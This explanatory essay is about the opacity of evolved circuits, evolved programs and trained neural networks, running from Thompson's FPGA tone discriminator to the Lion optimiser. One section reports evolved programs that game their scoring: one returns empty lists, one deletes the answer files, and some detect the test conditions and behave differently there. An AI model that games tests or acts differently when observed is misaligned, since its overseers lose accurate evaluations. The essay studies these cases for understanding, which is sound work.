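# Why the builders of evolved programs and neural networks often do not understand how they work

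## What it means not to understand a system you built

Evolving a program and training a neural network are both automatic searches for a working system that no person has designed. An evolutionary algorithm varies candidate systems at random and keeps those that score best. A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes until the formula gives good answers. Engineers have used evolutionary search to lay out electronic circuits and write programs, and neural networks underlie today's most capable AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots. People who run such a search can end up with a working system they cannot explain. This happened in the 1990s with a chip that an evolutionary algorithm configured to tell two audio tones apart.

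A programmer who writes a payroll program decides on the steps first. She knows that tax comes off after the pension contribution because she put the subtraction there, and if a payslip comes out wrong, she can go to the line responsible. Bugs may still surprise her, but a bug is a departure from her plan. When a search produces the program, its builder plans only how candidates are scored.

### The two loops

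The exclusive-or task is small enough to show this in full. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, which makes four cases. The right output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A small network for this task has two "hidden" units between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called a bias. It passes the result on if it is positive and passes on 0 otherwise. (Engineers call this rule a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) The output multiplies each hidden unit's value by one more weight and adds the two products. Eight numbers, six weights and two biases, define the whole network.

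An evolutionary algorithm could look for those eight numbers like this:

1. Make a hundred lists of eight random numbers. Each list is a candidate network.
2. Run every candidate on the four cases and score it by how close its outputs come to the right ones. The scoring rule is the fitness function.
3. Keep the twenty best lists and discard the rest.
4. Copy each survivor five times, adding small random amounts to some of the numbers. Many versions also splice pieces of two survivors together.
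5. Return to the scoring step with the new hundred, and stop once a candidate gets all four cases right.

The experimenter chooses the fitness function, the population size, the amount of variation and the form of each candidate. Nothing in the loop specifies what a hidden unit should do. A candidate survives if its outputs are close to the target outputs, however it computes them.

Neural-network training usually works on a single list of weights and calculates each change instead of trying random ones. The procedure runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would reduce that error. It then changes the weights accordingly. Suppose both inputs are 1, the hidden units hold 2 and 1, and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1.5. The output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 where it should be 0, a squared error of 0.25. The slope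 of the error is 2 for the first outgoing weight and 1 for the second, so with a step size of 0.1 they become 0.8 and −1.6, and the output for this case becomes 0. (A full training step would adjust the incoming weights too.) But the same change lowers the output for the case (1, 0), where the hidden units hold 1 and 0, from a correct 1 to 0.8, and the next step will push it back up. After many such steps the weights settle, if all goes well, at values where the errors in all four cases are small.

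The training examples give the correct outputs but not the correct values for the units between input and output, which is why textbooks call those units hidden. The same holds for large networks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how people design the rules of training, while the particular behaviours emerge from billions of adjusted weights.

### Four kinds of knowledge

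"Do they understand it?" is a poor question to ask about the people who ran the search, because they may know some things about the system very well and others not at all. Four kinds of knowledge need separate names:

- **Production:** how the system came about, meaning the data, the scoring rule and the search procedure.
- **Tested behaviour:** what the system does on inputs that somebody has tried.
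- **Mechanism:** the steps inside the system by which an input becomes an output.
- **Failure conditions:** the circumstances in which the system will stop giving right answers.

Someone who runs a search can know exactly how the resulting system was produced, down to the last random number, and can test its behaviour as much as they like. But they tend not to know the mechanism by which it produces its results. A system is opaque when people can run and inspect it but cannot explain that mechanism.

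Users usually care most about when a system will fail, and understanding its mechanism is only one way to find out. If a system computes exclusive-or on two inputs that are always 0 or 1, four tests cover every case, and finding any failures doesn't require knowing the mechanism. With thirty such inputs, there are more than a billion cases. When tests can't cover every case, the builder has to extrapolate from the cases tested, find a mathematical proof that covers the rest, or reason from the mechanism.

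### Exclusive-or with different weights

In *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, Cinar and Gaussier (2017) teach exclusive-or with a two-unit network from the textbook *Deep Learning*. The first row of the table below shows a network of this kind, where *a* and *b* are the inputs and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the hidden units. All four networks in the table give the right answer in all four cases.

| Network | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Output when *a* = *b* = ½ |
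|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | max(0, *a* + *b*) | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ | 1 |
| Counting, rescaled and reordered | max(0, 3.2*a* + 3.2*b* − 3.2) | max(0, 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*) | −0.625*h*₁ + 2.5*h*₂ | 1 |
| Lopsided | max(0, 0.4*a* + 0.8*b*) | max(0, 1.6*a* + 2.8*b* − 2) | 2.5*h*₁ − 1.25*h*₂ | 1.25 |
| Difference | max(0, *a* − *b*) | max(0, *b* − *a*) | *h*₁ + *h*₂ | 0 |

The counting network is easy to understand. Its first unit counts the ones. Its second unit stays at 0 unless there are two ones, in which case the network subtracts 2 from the count and outputs 0.

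The second row is the same network written with different numbers. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number, leaves the output unchanged for every input. Here the multipliers are 0.4 for the counting unit and 3.2 for the other, and the two units have also swapped places. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) shows that a layer of *d* hidden units has *d* independent scales and *d*! orderings, so ten units allow 3,628,800 orderings. The rescaling depends on the ReLU rule and fails for units with a smooth S-shaped response, though reordering works for those as well. Freely blending the hidden units into one another keeps the output the same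 only in networks without any such rule, whose layers just multiply and add, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

This disguise alone is weak evidence, because a patient reader can undo it by dividing the scales back out. The lopsided network is a stronger example. Its weights satisfy the equations for the four cases, but no rescaling turns them into the counting network. When only *b* is 1, the first unit contributes 2 and the second subtracts 1. When only *a* is 1, the first unit contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each step is easy to check, yet there seems to be no description of the whole network that is shorter or clearer than the arithmetic. A search that scores only the four outputs does not favor the counting network over this one.

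The last column matters when something fails. If a faulty sensor reports ½ on both inputs, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0, although the two behaved identically in tests. Someone who knew both mechanisms could have predicted these outputs without running either network.

Even a complete search through a tiny network may not single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to list every sub-network. They found 85 circuits (small groups of connected parts that do one job) that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. The units in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms by looking for places in the network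 where changing an internal value had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fit the network, in 159 different placements altogether. When they enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of logic-gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks.

These are toy networks, and some of the surplus explanations probably pass only because the tests are lenient. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, and they accept that an explanation which predicts and controls behaviour may be good enough even if it is not the only one. Still, they could see every number in the network and could not tell from those numbers which explanation was right.

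### Access and explanation

People often object to calling neural networks black boxes. "AI is easy to control", an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, calls them white boxes because anyone who has the weights can read every weight, watch every intermediate value and change whatever they like, none of which is possible with a brain. Henry (2026), in a personal blog post titled *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, argues more cautiously that a language model is a black box to a customer who can only exchange text with it because the customer's access is limited, and that anyone who has the weights can look inside. He also concedes that nobody fully understands these models.

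The objection is right that access helps a great deal. A researcher can switch off one unit, run the same input again and see exactly what changed. Byrnes (2023) grants this in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, but notes that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it did not answer "banana". By contrast, the designers of an aeroplane can usually find out fairly quickly why it pitches left in low air pressure, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) can usually do the same for the kernel's behaviour. Aeroplanes and kernels are complicated too, so complexity alone does not explain the difference. Their makers put most of the mechanism there for reasons they can return to when explaining what it does.

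Henry's comparison supports the same point, perhaps against his intention. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. Large artificial networks may present a further obstacle if, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, single units store several unrelated concepts at once.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers met this problem earlier, in computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning those that matter for knowing what the process delivers. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes this knowledge impossible. Humphreys thought that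 most simulations are essentially opaque because they run through too many steps too fast for any person or group to follow.

The definition adds to the black-box metaphor by tying opacity to a particular person at a particular time. Research can therefore reduce opacity, and a program can become opaque to a company when its only author retires. The definition also separates ignorance that someone could fix from ignorance that human limits make unavoidable.

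The weak part of this definition is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that if the relevant elements are large chunks of a computation, a scientist may well know them all, and then the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The problem is worse for neural networks. If every multiplication counts as relevant, a language model is essentially opaque, but so is the Linux kernel, since no one follows every instruction the processor executes. If only larger meaningful parts count, nobody has a list of them for a trained network.

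Beisbart's second criticism is that someone can know every step of a computation without understanding its outcome. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not grasp which earlier values were the reason for a later one, and she may be unable to say what would have happened if some step had gone differently. Beisbart therefore proposes to measure opacity by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. This measure fits trained networks better than a count of unknown steps. It also connects how a system works with the conditions under which it fails, since both things Susan may not know concern what depends on what.

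Beisbart finds that people can realistically have one kind of explanation for simulations. Climate scientists know their model's starting state and equations, and they can gather evidence that the program solves those equations well enough. So they can say why HadCM3, a British climate model, predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100, even if they would struggle to say, without another run, how a different treatment of clouds would change the figure. His article covers only simulations, but the comparison suggests why trained networks are harder to explain. Nobody wrote down equations for the network to solve on the way from a prompt to "apple", so a researcher has to reconstruct that level of description before giving the same kind of explanation.

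### Code that nobody has read

Not every unexplained system is opaque in this way. A company may run a million lines of ordinary code that no current employee has read. Newman (2016), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, argues that any opacity in simulations comes from developers neglecting good engineering practice and leaving software that is hard to maintain. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disagrees, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from anyone's shortcomings.

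The practical test is whether a competent reader can work out a system's mechanism by studying it for long enough. Ordinary code has named variables, functions with a purpose and perhaps comments, all put there by someone for a reason. A patient reader can work out how it operates, though a few notorious bugs have taken years. Reading a neural network's entire list of weights leaves the reader with little more understanding than before. Evolved programs can pass or fail this test. Each line may be legal code that any programmer can follow, but no programmer had a reason for writing it, so the only way to find out whether the whole program has a mechanism that a person can state is to take it apart.

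## Evolved circuits and programs that were taken apart

Few other evolved systems are documented as completely as the chip that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved to tell two audio tones apart. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1997) describes every stage of the experiment in enough detail to follow. Thompson and a co-author, Layzell, later spent considerable effort finding out how the circuit worked, and they published what they could and could not explain.

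### The tone experiment

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of identical cells. Bits in an on-chip memory set each cell's function and connections, so writing new bits produces a different circuit on the same chip. Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 by 64 cells, and confined the experiment to a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs (AND, OR and so on), take its inputs from any of its four neighbours, and pass a neighbour's signal through unchanged. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, described one candidate circuit.

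The circuit had to put out a steady 5 volts when its input was a square wave at one of two frequencies, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and a steady 0 volts when it was at the other. A circuit with a clock signal can do this easily by counting ticks during one cycle of the wave. Thompson provided no clock and no off-chip components that could have timed the wave. The chip's cells react within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the waves they had to measure, and many people thought the task was impossible.

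He started with fifty random strings. A desktop PC loaded each one into the real chip, fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and recorded the output voltage summed over each burst. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × | *k*₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two nearly equal constants that Thompson tuned so that a circuit which merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The formula rewards a large difference between the average voltages for the two tones, and because it takes the absolute value, either tone may get the high voltage. An earlier scoring rule, which only checked whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed. Thompson's explanation is that the score has to register very small improvements, or the search has nothing to build on. The best string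 passed unchanged into each new generation. The other 49 came from splicing and mutating parents, with high scorers more likely to be parents and an average of 2.7 mutations per string.

In the first generation, the best circuit put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was roughly copying its input. At generation 2,550, the oscilloscope showed waveforms that Thompson writes would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. A logic gate is physically a small group of transistors with very high amplification, and these gates were behaving as amplifiers. The output trace looked perfect by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around 4,100. Thompson ended the run at generation 5,000, after two or three weeks. He notes that it took no human time, because he was busy with another project.

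To find out how much of the corner the circuit was using, Thompson first ruled out every cell with no wired path to the output, which removed about half of them. A program then repeatedly picked a cell at random, fixed ("clamped") its output at 0 or 1, and retested the circuit. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place. Some cells had so little effect individually that the program missed them, so Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to see whether a clamp had introduced an occasional spike. The circuit needed 32 cells.

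Some of those 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of them in the top-left corner added stray pulses or a short delay. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, although no other cell took input from it. Thompson suggested that these cells might act through the shared power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

### Heat, and a different piece of silicon

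During the run, the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C. At that temperature, the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for square waves of 4.5 kHz and above and a steady 0 volts for 1.6 kHz and below, so the 10 kHz and 1 kHz test tones were both well clear of the switching frequencies. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. These temperature changes shifted the switching frequencies. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts, and when it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit has no clock, so its only time reference is the physical behaviour of its parts, and their resistance, capacitance and signal delay all vary with temperature.

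The circuit's performance also depended on where it was on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into another 10 by 10 region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. A different member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He and Layzell later tried the circuit on a second, nominally identical chip, where it also did worse.

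Every test took place on one patch of silicon at roughly one temperature, so a circuit that depended on both lost no points. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that he later created a controlled environment of this kind, the "Evolvatron". This remedy widens the range of tested conditions without requiring anyone to understand how the circuit works, but Thompson conceded that no set of tests would cover every combination of conditions.

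Human designers avoid such dependence by giving up most of what a chip can physically do. As Thompson describes their method, they split a system into parts small enough to understand, restrict how the parts may affect one another, and then repeat this at higher levels. In digital design, one restriction is that a signal may loop back to affect its own source only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock. Every gate then has time to settle at 0 or 1 before its inputs change, so an engineer can treat the circuit as logic and ignore the physics. Thompson's search was free to break this rule, so nobody could assume that the result was a logic circuit.

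### How Thompson and Layzell analysed it

In 1999, Thompson and Layzell published an analysis of this circuit, which they considered probably the most bizarre evolved circuit yet reported. They warned that an evolved system may not divide into parts with separate functions, in which case nobody can explain it in the usual way, by saying what each part does. So they asked narrower questions, above all whether an engineer could trust the circuit to keep working.

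They first raised the input frequency slowly from 1 kHz to 10 kHz. The output flickered between low and high rather than drifting through intermediate voltages, and it spent more time high as the frequency rose. This suggested that some of the circuit might be digital after all, so they drew the whole circuit as an ordinary logic diagram and treated the drawing as a temporary assumption.

The diagram had three parts, labelled A, B and C, and several feedback loops that broke the rule about clock ticks. But it also had many gates, such as AND and OR, in which one input can determine the output. (If one input of an AND gate is 0, the other makes no difference.) Whenever the circuit's input was high, these gates settled one after another until they had cut every loop in A and B. This took about 20 nanoseconds, after which A and B stayed fixed until the input fell. Part C, which supplied the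 output, was a loop that tended to settle at a constant 0 or 1.

They also noticed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit could classify a single high pulse, which nobody had selected it to do. The output went high after a pulse of 50 microseconds (half a cycle of the 10 kHz tone) and low after one of 500 microseconds (half a cycle of the 1 kHz tone). It reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. How long the input stayed low between pulses had no effect.

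The output depends on how long the pulse lasted, so something in the chip must change during the pulse. But all the logic stops changing within the first 20 nanoseconds, and the pulse lasts at least 2,500 times as long.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity in several ways. Power consumption, which rises when internal voltages change, fell back to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes broke the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity during a pulse. Very brief spikes might have been lost on the way to the pin, so they designed a spike detector using two of the chip's own cells, but it detected nothing.

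Next they tried to reproduce the circuit elsewhere. A software simulation could not tell the tones apart, however they varied its delays and stray capacitances, and neither could a copy they assembled from separate small chips, with relative delays modelled on the original's. In both versions the logic again came to rest during the pulse, which supported their reading of the diagram. But since neither version worked, the original had to be relying on something in the FPGA that the diagram left out.

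The researchers found their most useful clue by going back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, this circuit's output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell got an input that its function ignored.

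Thompson and Layzell then found similar oscillations inside Part A of the final circuit, and could give most of the mechanism:

1. While the input is high, the logic in all three parts is at rest.
2. When the input falls, Part A begins to oscillate, and the way it starts depends on how long the pulse lasted.
3. During the first 100 nanoseconds or so, B and C convert that difference into a steady 0 or 1.
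4. The loop in Part C holds the value while the rest of the circuit goes on oscillating.

They could simulate how B and C work, and the simulation also accounted for the grey cells. The conversion depends on how long signals take to travel from A to B and C, and every grey cell lies on that path or right beside it. When they changed those delays in the simulation, the effect resembled that of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. Popular retellings often say the grey cells work by magnetism, an idea that probably comes from Thompson's early suggestion of electromagnetic coupling. According to the later analysis, the cells fine-tune a few sensitive delays, though it does not establish how a cell physically affects the delay of a signal next to it.

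The second step remains unexplained. Thompson and Layzell wrote, "We still do not understand fully how it works." They ruled out hidden circuit activity, gates hovering between 0 and 1, and the chip's own heating. Their best guess was a stray capacitance somewhere in the silicon that slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

### Judging reliability without the whole mechanism

Thompson and Layzell could still conclude that the circuit's internal dynamics were highly unlikely to make it misbehave in the long term. Even simple systems with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then switch abruptly to different behaviour, and the search tested each candidate for only five seconds, which is too short to detect this. But the analysis had shown that every high half-cycle of the input forces all the logic into the same fixed state. This resets the feedback loops at least a thousand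 times a second, so a slow build-up towards a new pattern has no time to develop.

The conclusion covers only the circuit's own dynamics, so it does not rule out failures caused by ageing components or a hot room. The argument also has a gap. Whatever registers the length of the pulse must be a physical change that the fixed logic state does not capture, and resetting the logic may not reset that change. In their measurements, however, the circuit classified a pulse correctly with as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on each side of it, so whatever carries the timing information seems to clear quickly.

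The builders could thus rule out one kind of failure with some confidence, although they still did not understand a central step of the mechanism. They needed one particular fact, which they got by disabling some parts of the circuit and recording from others, much as a neuroscientist studies a brain.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

For about two decades, almost nobody could evolve a circuit bit by bit on an FPGA. Whitley and colleagues explain that Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's work, and that manufacturers stopped publishing how configuration bits map onto the hardware, which researchers need to know for such experiments, and began to encrypt the bits. Work on reverse-engineering the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA, made these experiments possible again.

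Whitley and colleagues loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four nominally identical iCE40 chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. They then evolved an oscillator, a task Thompson had tackled before the tone experiment. The evolved circuit produced no measurable output on two of three other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. When they heated the original chip to about 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped until the chip cooled. The dependence on heat and on the individual chip was therefore not unique to Thompson's hardware. The team was still working on the tone task when they published.

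*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports success with the tone task itself, on the same iCE40 family, so the search has now been shown to work on two quite different chip designs. In 2004, Harding and Miller published a tone discriminator evolved in liquid crystal, according to the reference list of *Discovering Boolean Gates in Slime Mould* (2016). These results don't explain what registered the pulse length in Thompson's circuit. That effect was specific to a discontinued chip, and neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version showed it.

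### Code that grows

Evolved software ought to be easier to explain, since a program is text and does not depend on the weather. Genetic programming, the use of an evolutionary algorithm to produce programs, has a difficulty of its own, which is that the programs grow. Over a long run they tend to get longer while their scores hardly improve. Practitioners call this bloat, and much of the added code does nothing. Suppose the experimenter wants *x*² + *x*. The search might deliver

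*x*·*x* + *x* + (*x* − *x*)·(3*x* + 7)

which is correct for every *x*, because the last term is always zero.

One common explanation for why evolved programs grow is that a random change to inert code does no harm, so a program with more inert code has more surviving offspring than a shorter one with the same score. Another is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so random variation tends to make programs longer. A score that counts only correct answers does not limit this growth, so experimenters usually set a maximum size or deduct points for length.

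Inert code such as (*x* − *x*) is easy to find and remove with school algebra, but other inert code is harder to identify. If a program's tests all use values of *x* below 100, deleting a branch that runs only when *x* is greater than 1,000 won't change the score, but the branch could matter a great deal in use. Thompson's clamping procedure has the same limitation, since it can show only that a cell contributes nothing under the test conditions. In newer systems such as AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the changes, so the evolved code looks more like a programmer's.

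### Unreadable code in Avida

Code in which every instruction does several jobs is harder to understand than code with inert parts, which the reader can delete. In Avida, a software world for studying evolution, small programs copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for processor time, and they get more of it by performing logical operations. In *In search of an evolutionary coding style*, Lundh recalls a 1998 talk by Chris Adami of Caltech about these programs. As Lundh recalls it, Adami said that the evolved code eventually becomes "almost totally unreadable" because it never uses anything only once, and he called it a kind of madman's code.

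Using the same code for more than one job makes a program harder to understand and change. In a payroll program, the line that subtracts tax does only that. If it were also part of the loop that prints the payslips, a reader would have to follow both jobs to understand the line, and a programmer could not correct one job without risking the other.

To measure the difference, Lundh applied a set of standard measures of code complexity, devised by Maurice Halstead in the 1970s, to one evolved program. The program had appeared after 19,441 generations and performed several logical operations besides copying itself. Halstead's measures are calculated from counts of operators (the actions in a program) and operands (the things acted on). The evolved program had 19 distinct operators and 3 distinct operands, and the operands occurred 31 times in total. Halstead's "difficulty" is the number of distinct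 operators times the total occurrences of operands, divided by twice the number of distinct operands, which here is 19 × 31 / 6, or about 98. Lundh also estimated the counts for two hand-written programs with the same functions, one with almost no loops and one with a loop for every logical task. In a plot of the results, the two hand-written programs were closer to each other than to the evolved one.

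This is very little evidence, as Lundh makes clear. He had one evolved program and had only simulated writing the other two. Halstead's measures also count symbols, and a high count does not prove that a patient reader would fail to understand the program. Adami's remark is better evidence that evolved programs are unreadable, because he worked with such programs, though we have the remark only second-hand.

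### High scores without the task

Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, but he could not fully explain how. Evolved programs can also get a perfect score without doing the task, and sometimes people discover this only by inspecting the program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such surprises from researchers in the field.

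The GenProg system repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. In one evaluation, the faulty program was supposed to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order.

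In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, but the researchers read the programs and saw that they were still broken. One program had deleted the files of correct answers when it ran, which caused the scoring code to give full marks to it and all the others.

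Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed the edible objects in every generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. Some networks scored very well despite having almost no connections and ignoring most of their sensory input. Closer analysis showed that the experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by reversing whatever had happened last time, without using any information about the object. Randomising the order solved the problem.

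Testing a program outside its normal environment can also be misleading. Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying rate in an isolated test and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. He discovered that the inputs in the isolated test never changed, and that the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. After he made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting operations randomly, only some of the time, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

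In these cases, the mechanism was easy to understand once someone looked. Returning an empty list is simpler than sorting, and alternating between two answers is simpler than learning. The researchers had not understood the systems because they relied on the score, and reading the program or tracing its connections was enough to reveal the mechanism. Thompson and Layzell, however, looked very hard and still had a step missing from their explanation. People who say that nobody understands an evolved system may mean either situation. The difference matters in practice because in the first, an afternoon's inspection may be enough to explain the system.

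### How typical these cases are

One well-documented case, Thompson's circuit, is enough to prove that a search can produce a working system whose maker cannot explain it. It also shows that such a system can later be at least partly understood, since two people with an oscilloscope recovered most of its mechanism. *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* (Sekanina, 2005) makes a much broader claim, that in general we do not understand how and why an evolved system performs its computation. Case reports cannot support that claim, because nobody chose the cases at random.

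Thompson removed the usual design rules on purpose, to see what evolution would do without them. Most researchers who evolve circuits don't work this way. Whitley and colleagues note that evolution in simulation is far more common, because manufacturers need designs that work on any chip, and a circuit evolved in simulation cannot exploit physical effects that the simulator leaves out. The 2018 collection of anecdotes is even more selective. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and printed 32 as "greatest hits". They also say that most such surprises never reach print, because researchers fix the fault and carry on. So the published cases are unusually striking, and an unknown number of duller ones are missing. No one has counted how many evolved systems there were in all, or how many their makers could explain.

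## Programs discovered or written by AI systems

People who discover a program can be unsure why it works so well, even when it is short and easy to read. In 2023, Google researchers used evolutionary search to find one such program, which consists of six lines of ordinary arithmetic. Another team published an account of what problem it solves only eight months later.

### The Lion optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns the slopes of the error into changes to a network's weights during training. The simplest one, used in the exclusive-or example, subtracts the slope times a step size from each weight. AdamW, a more elaborate rule that people designed, was a standard choice for large networks when Chen, Liang and colleagues set out to find a better one. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), they treated the optimiser as a short program and evolved it.

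The search began with a thousand copies of AdamW. In each cycle, the software picked two programs at random, copied the better one with a mutation, and discarded the oldest program in the population. A mutation could insert a statement, delete one or change one of its arguments, and the statements drew on about 45 mathematical functions. To score a program, the software used it to train a small network, which took up to twenty minutes on one chip, and tested that network on fresh data. One run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Many that did well on small networks did badly on larger ones, so the researchers tried the best candidates on tasks ten times larger, then a hundred times larger, and kept those that still beat AdamW. When more than two million programs were generated at random instead, the best was still clearly worse than AdamW.

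They called the winner Lion, from "evolved sign momentum". For each weight *w*, it uses the current slope of the error, *g*, and a running average of past slopes, *m*, which engineers call momentum. The user chooses a step size, η, and a weight decay, λ, which sets how strongly the rule pulls every weight towards zero. One step goes like this:

1. Blend the average with the current slope: *c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*.
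2. Change the weight: new *w* = *w* − η × (sign(*c*) + λ*w*), where sign(*c*) is 1 if *c* is positive and −1 if it is negative.
3. Update the average: new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*.

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its average slope is 0.02 and its current slope is −0.3, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The blend is 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012, so its sign is −1. The weight becomes 0.5 − 0.001 × (−1 + 0.5) = 0.5005, and the average becomes 0.0198 − 0.003 = 0.0168. A second weight of 0.5, with an average slope of 0 and a current slope of only −0.0003, also moves to 0.5005, because the rule uses only the sign of the blend.

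### From twenty-one statements to six

The program the search produced looked nothing like this. It had 21 statements, including one that subtracted a variable from itself and another that took the tangent of a constant and stored the result, which was never used. Such inert code is familiar from genetic programming, and it made up about 70 per cent of the statements by the end of a typical run of the search. Software traced which statements the output depended on and removed the rest, leaving 12.

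People did the rest by hand. Three of the remaining statements squared a number, took the square root of the result, and divided the original number by that root. This is a roundabout way of computing the number's sign. For the blend in the example above, it gives −0.012 / √0.000144 = −1.

The two running averages took more algebra. With its constants rounded, the evolved program computed *m* = 0.1*g* + 0.9*v* and then set *v* to −0.1*g* + 1.1*m*. Substituting the first line into the second gives 0.01*g* + 0.99*v*, which is an ordinary slow-moving average, so only one average needs to be stored. The second line looks like a mistake on its own because it gives the new value a negative weight, which no ordinary average does. The evolved constant was 1.109 before it was rounded to 1.1, which makes the weight on *v* 0.998 instead of 0.99. As a result, the influence of old slopes fades several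 times faster in the Lion that people use than in the one the search found.

Chen and colleagues also deleted two functions, one that capped the size of the slopes and one that took their arcsine, because their tests showed no loss of quality without them, though they had no proof. Thompson's evidence that his clamped cells were idle was similarly limited to the conditions he tried.

The researchers who read the program helped produce its readable version. They could do this because they had chosen to search over short programs, which they expected to be easier to analyse than a neural network trained to do the same job.

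### What Lion turned out to be doing

The steps of the optimiser Lion are easy to follow, but it is much harder to say why they train better networks, and sometimes they don't. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, one network reached 77.4 per cent accuracy with Lion and 75.5 per cent with AdamW, another optimiser. When the researchers varied the training images heavily, which is common practice, the gap fell to about 0.7 points. Language models trained on a very large body of text predicted the next word equally well with Lion and with a third optimiser, Adafactor, although the Lion models did somewhat better on a set of language tasks.

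The Google team's intuition was that keeping only the sign adds noise, and that noise during training often helps a network with new data. Two measurements fit this explanation, though neither shows that the noise caused the gains. The network trained with Lion had a higher error on its training images than the one trained with AdamW, despite doing better on new images. When the researchers added random noise to the finished weights, the Lion network's training error rose only to 1.37, compared with 3.74 for the AdamW network.

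In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) at the University of Texas at Austin (the first author is a different Chen) asked the narrower question of what Lion is minimising. They noted that a rule found by random search comes with no theoretical guarantee, and that its good results, however many, cover only a finite number of tasks.

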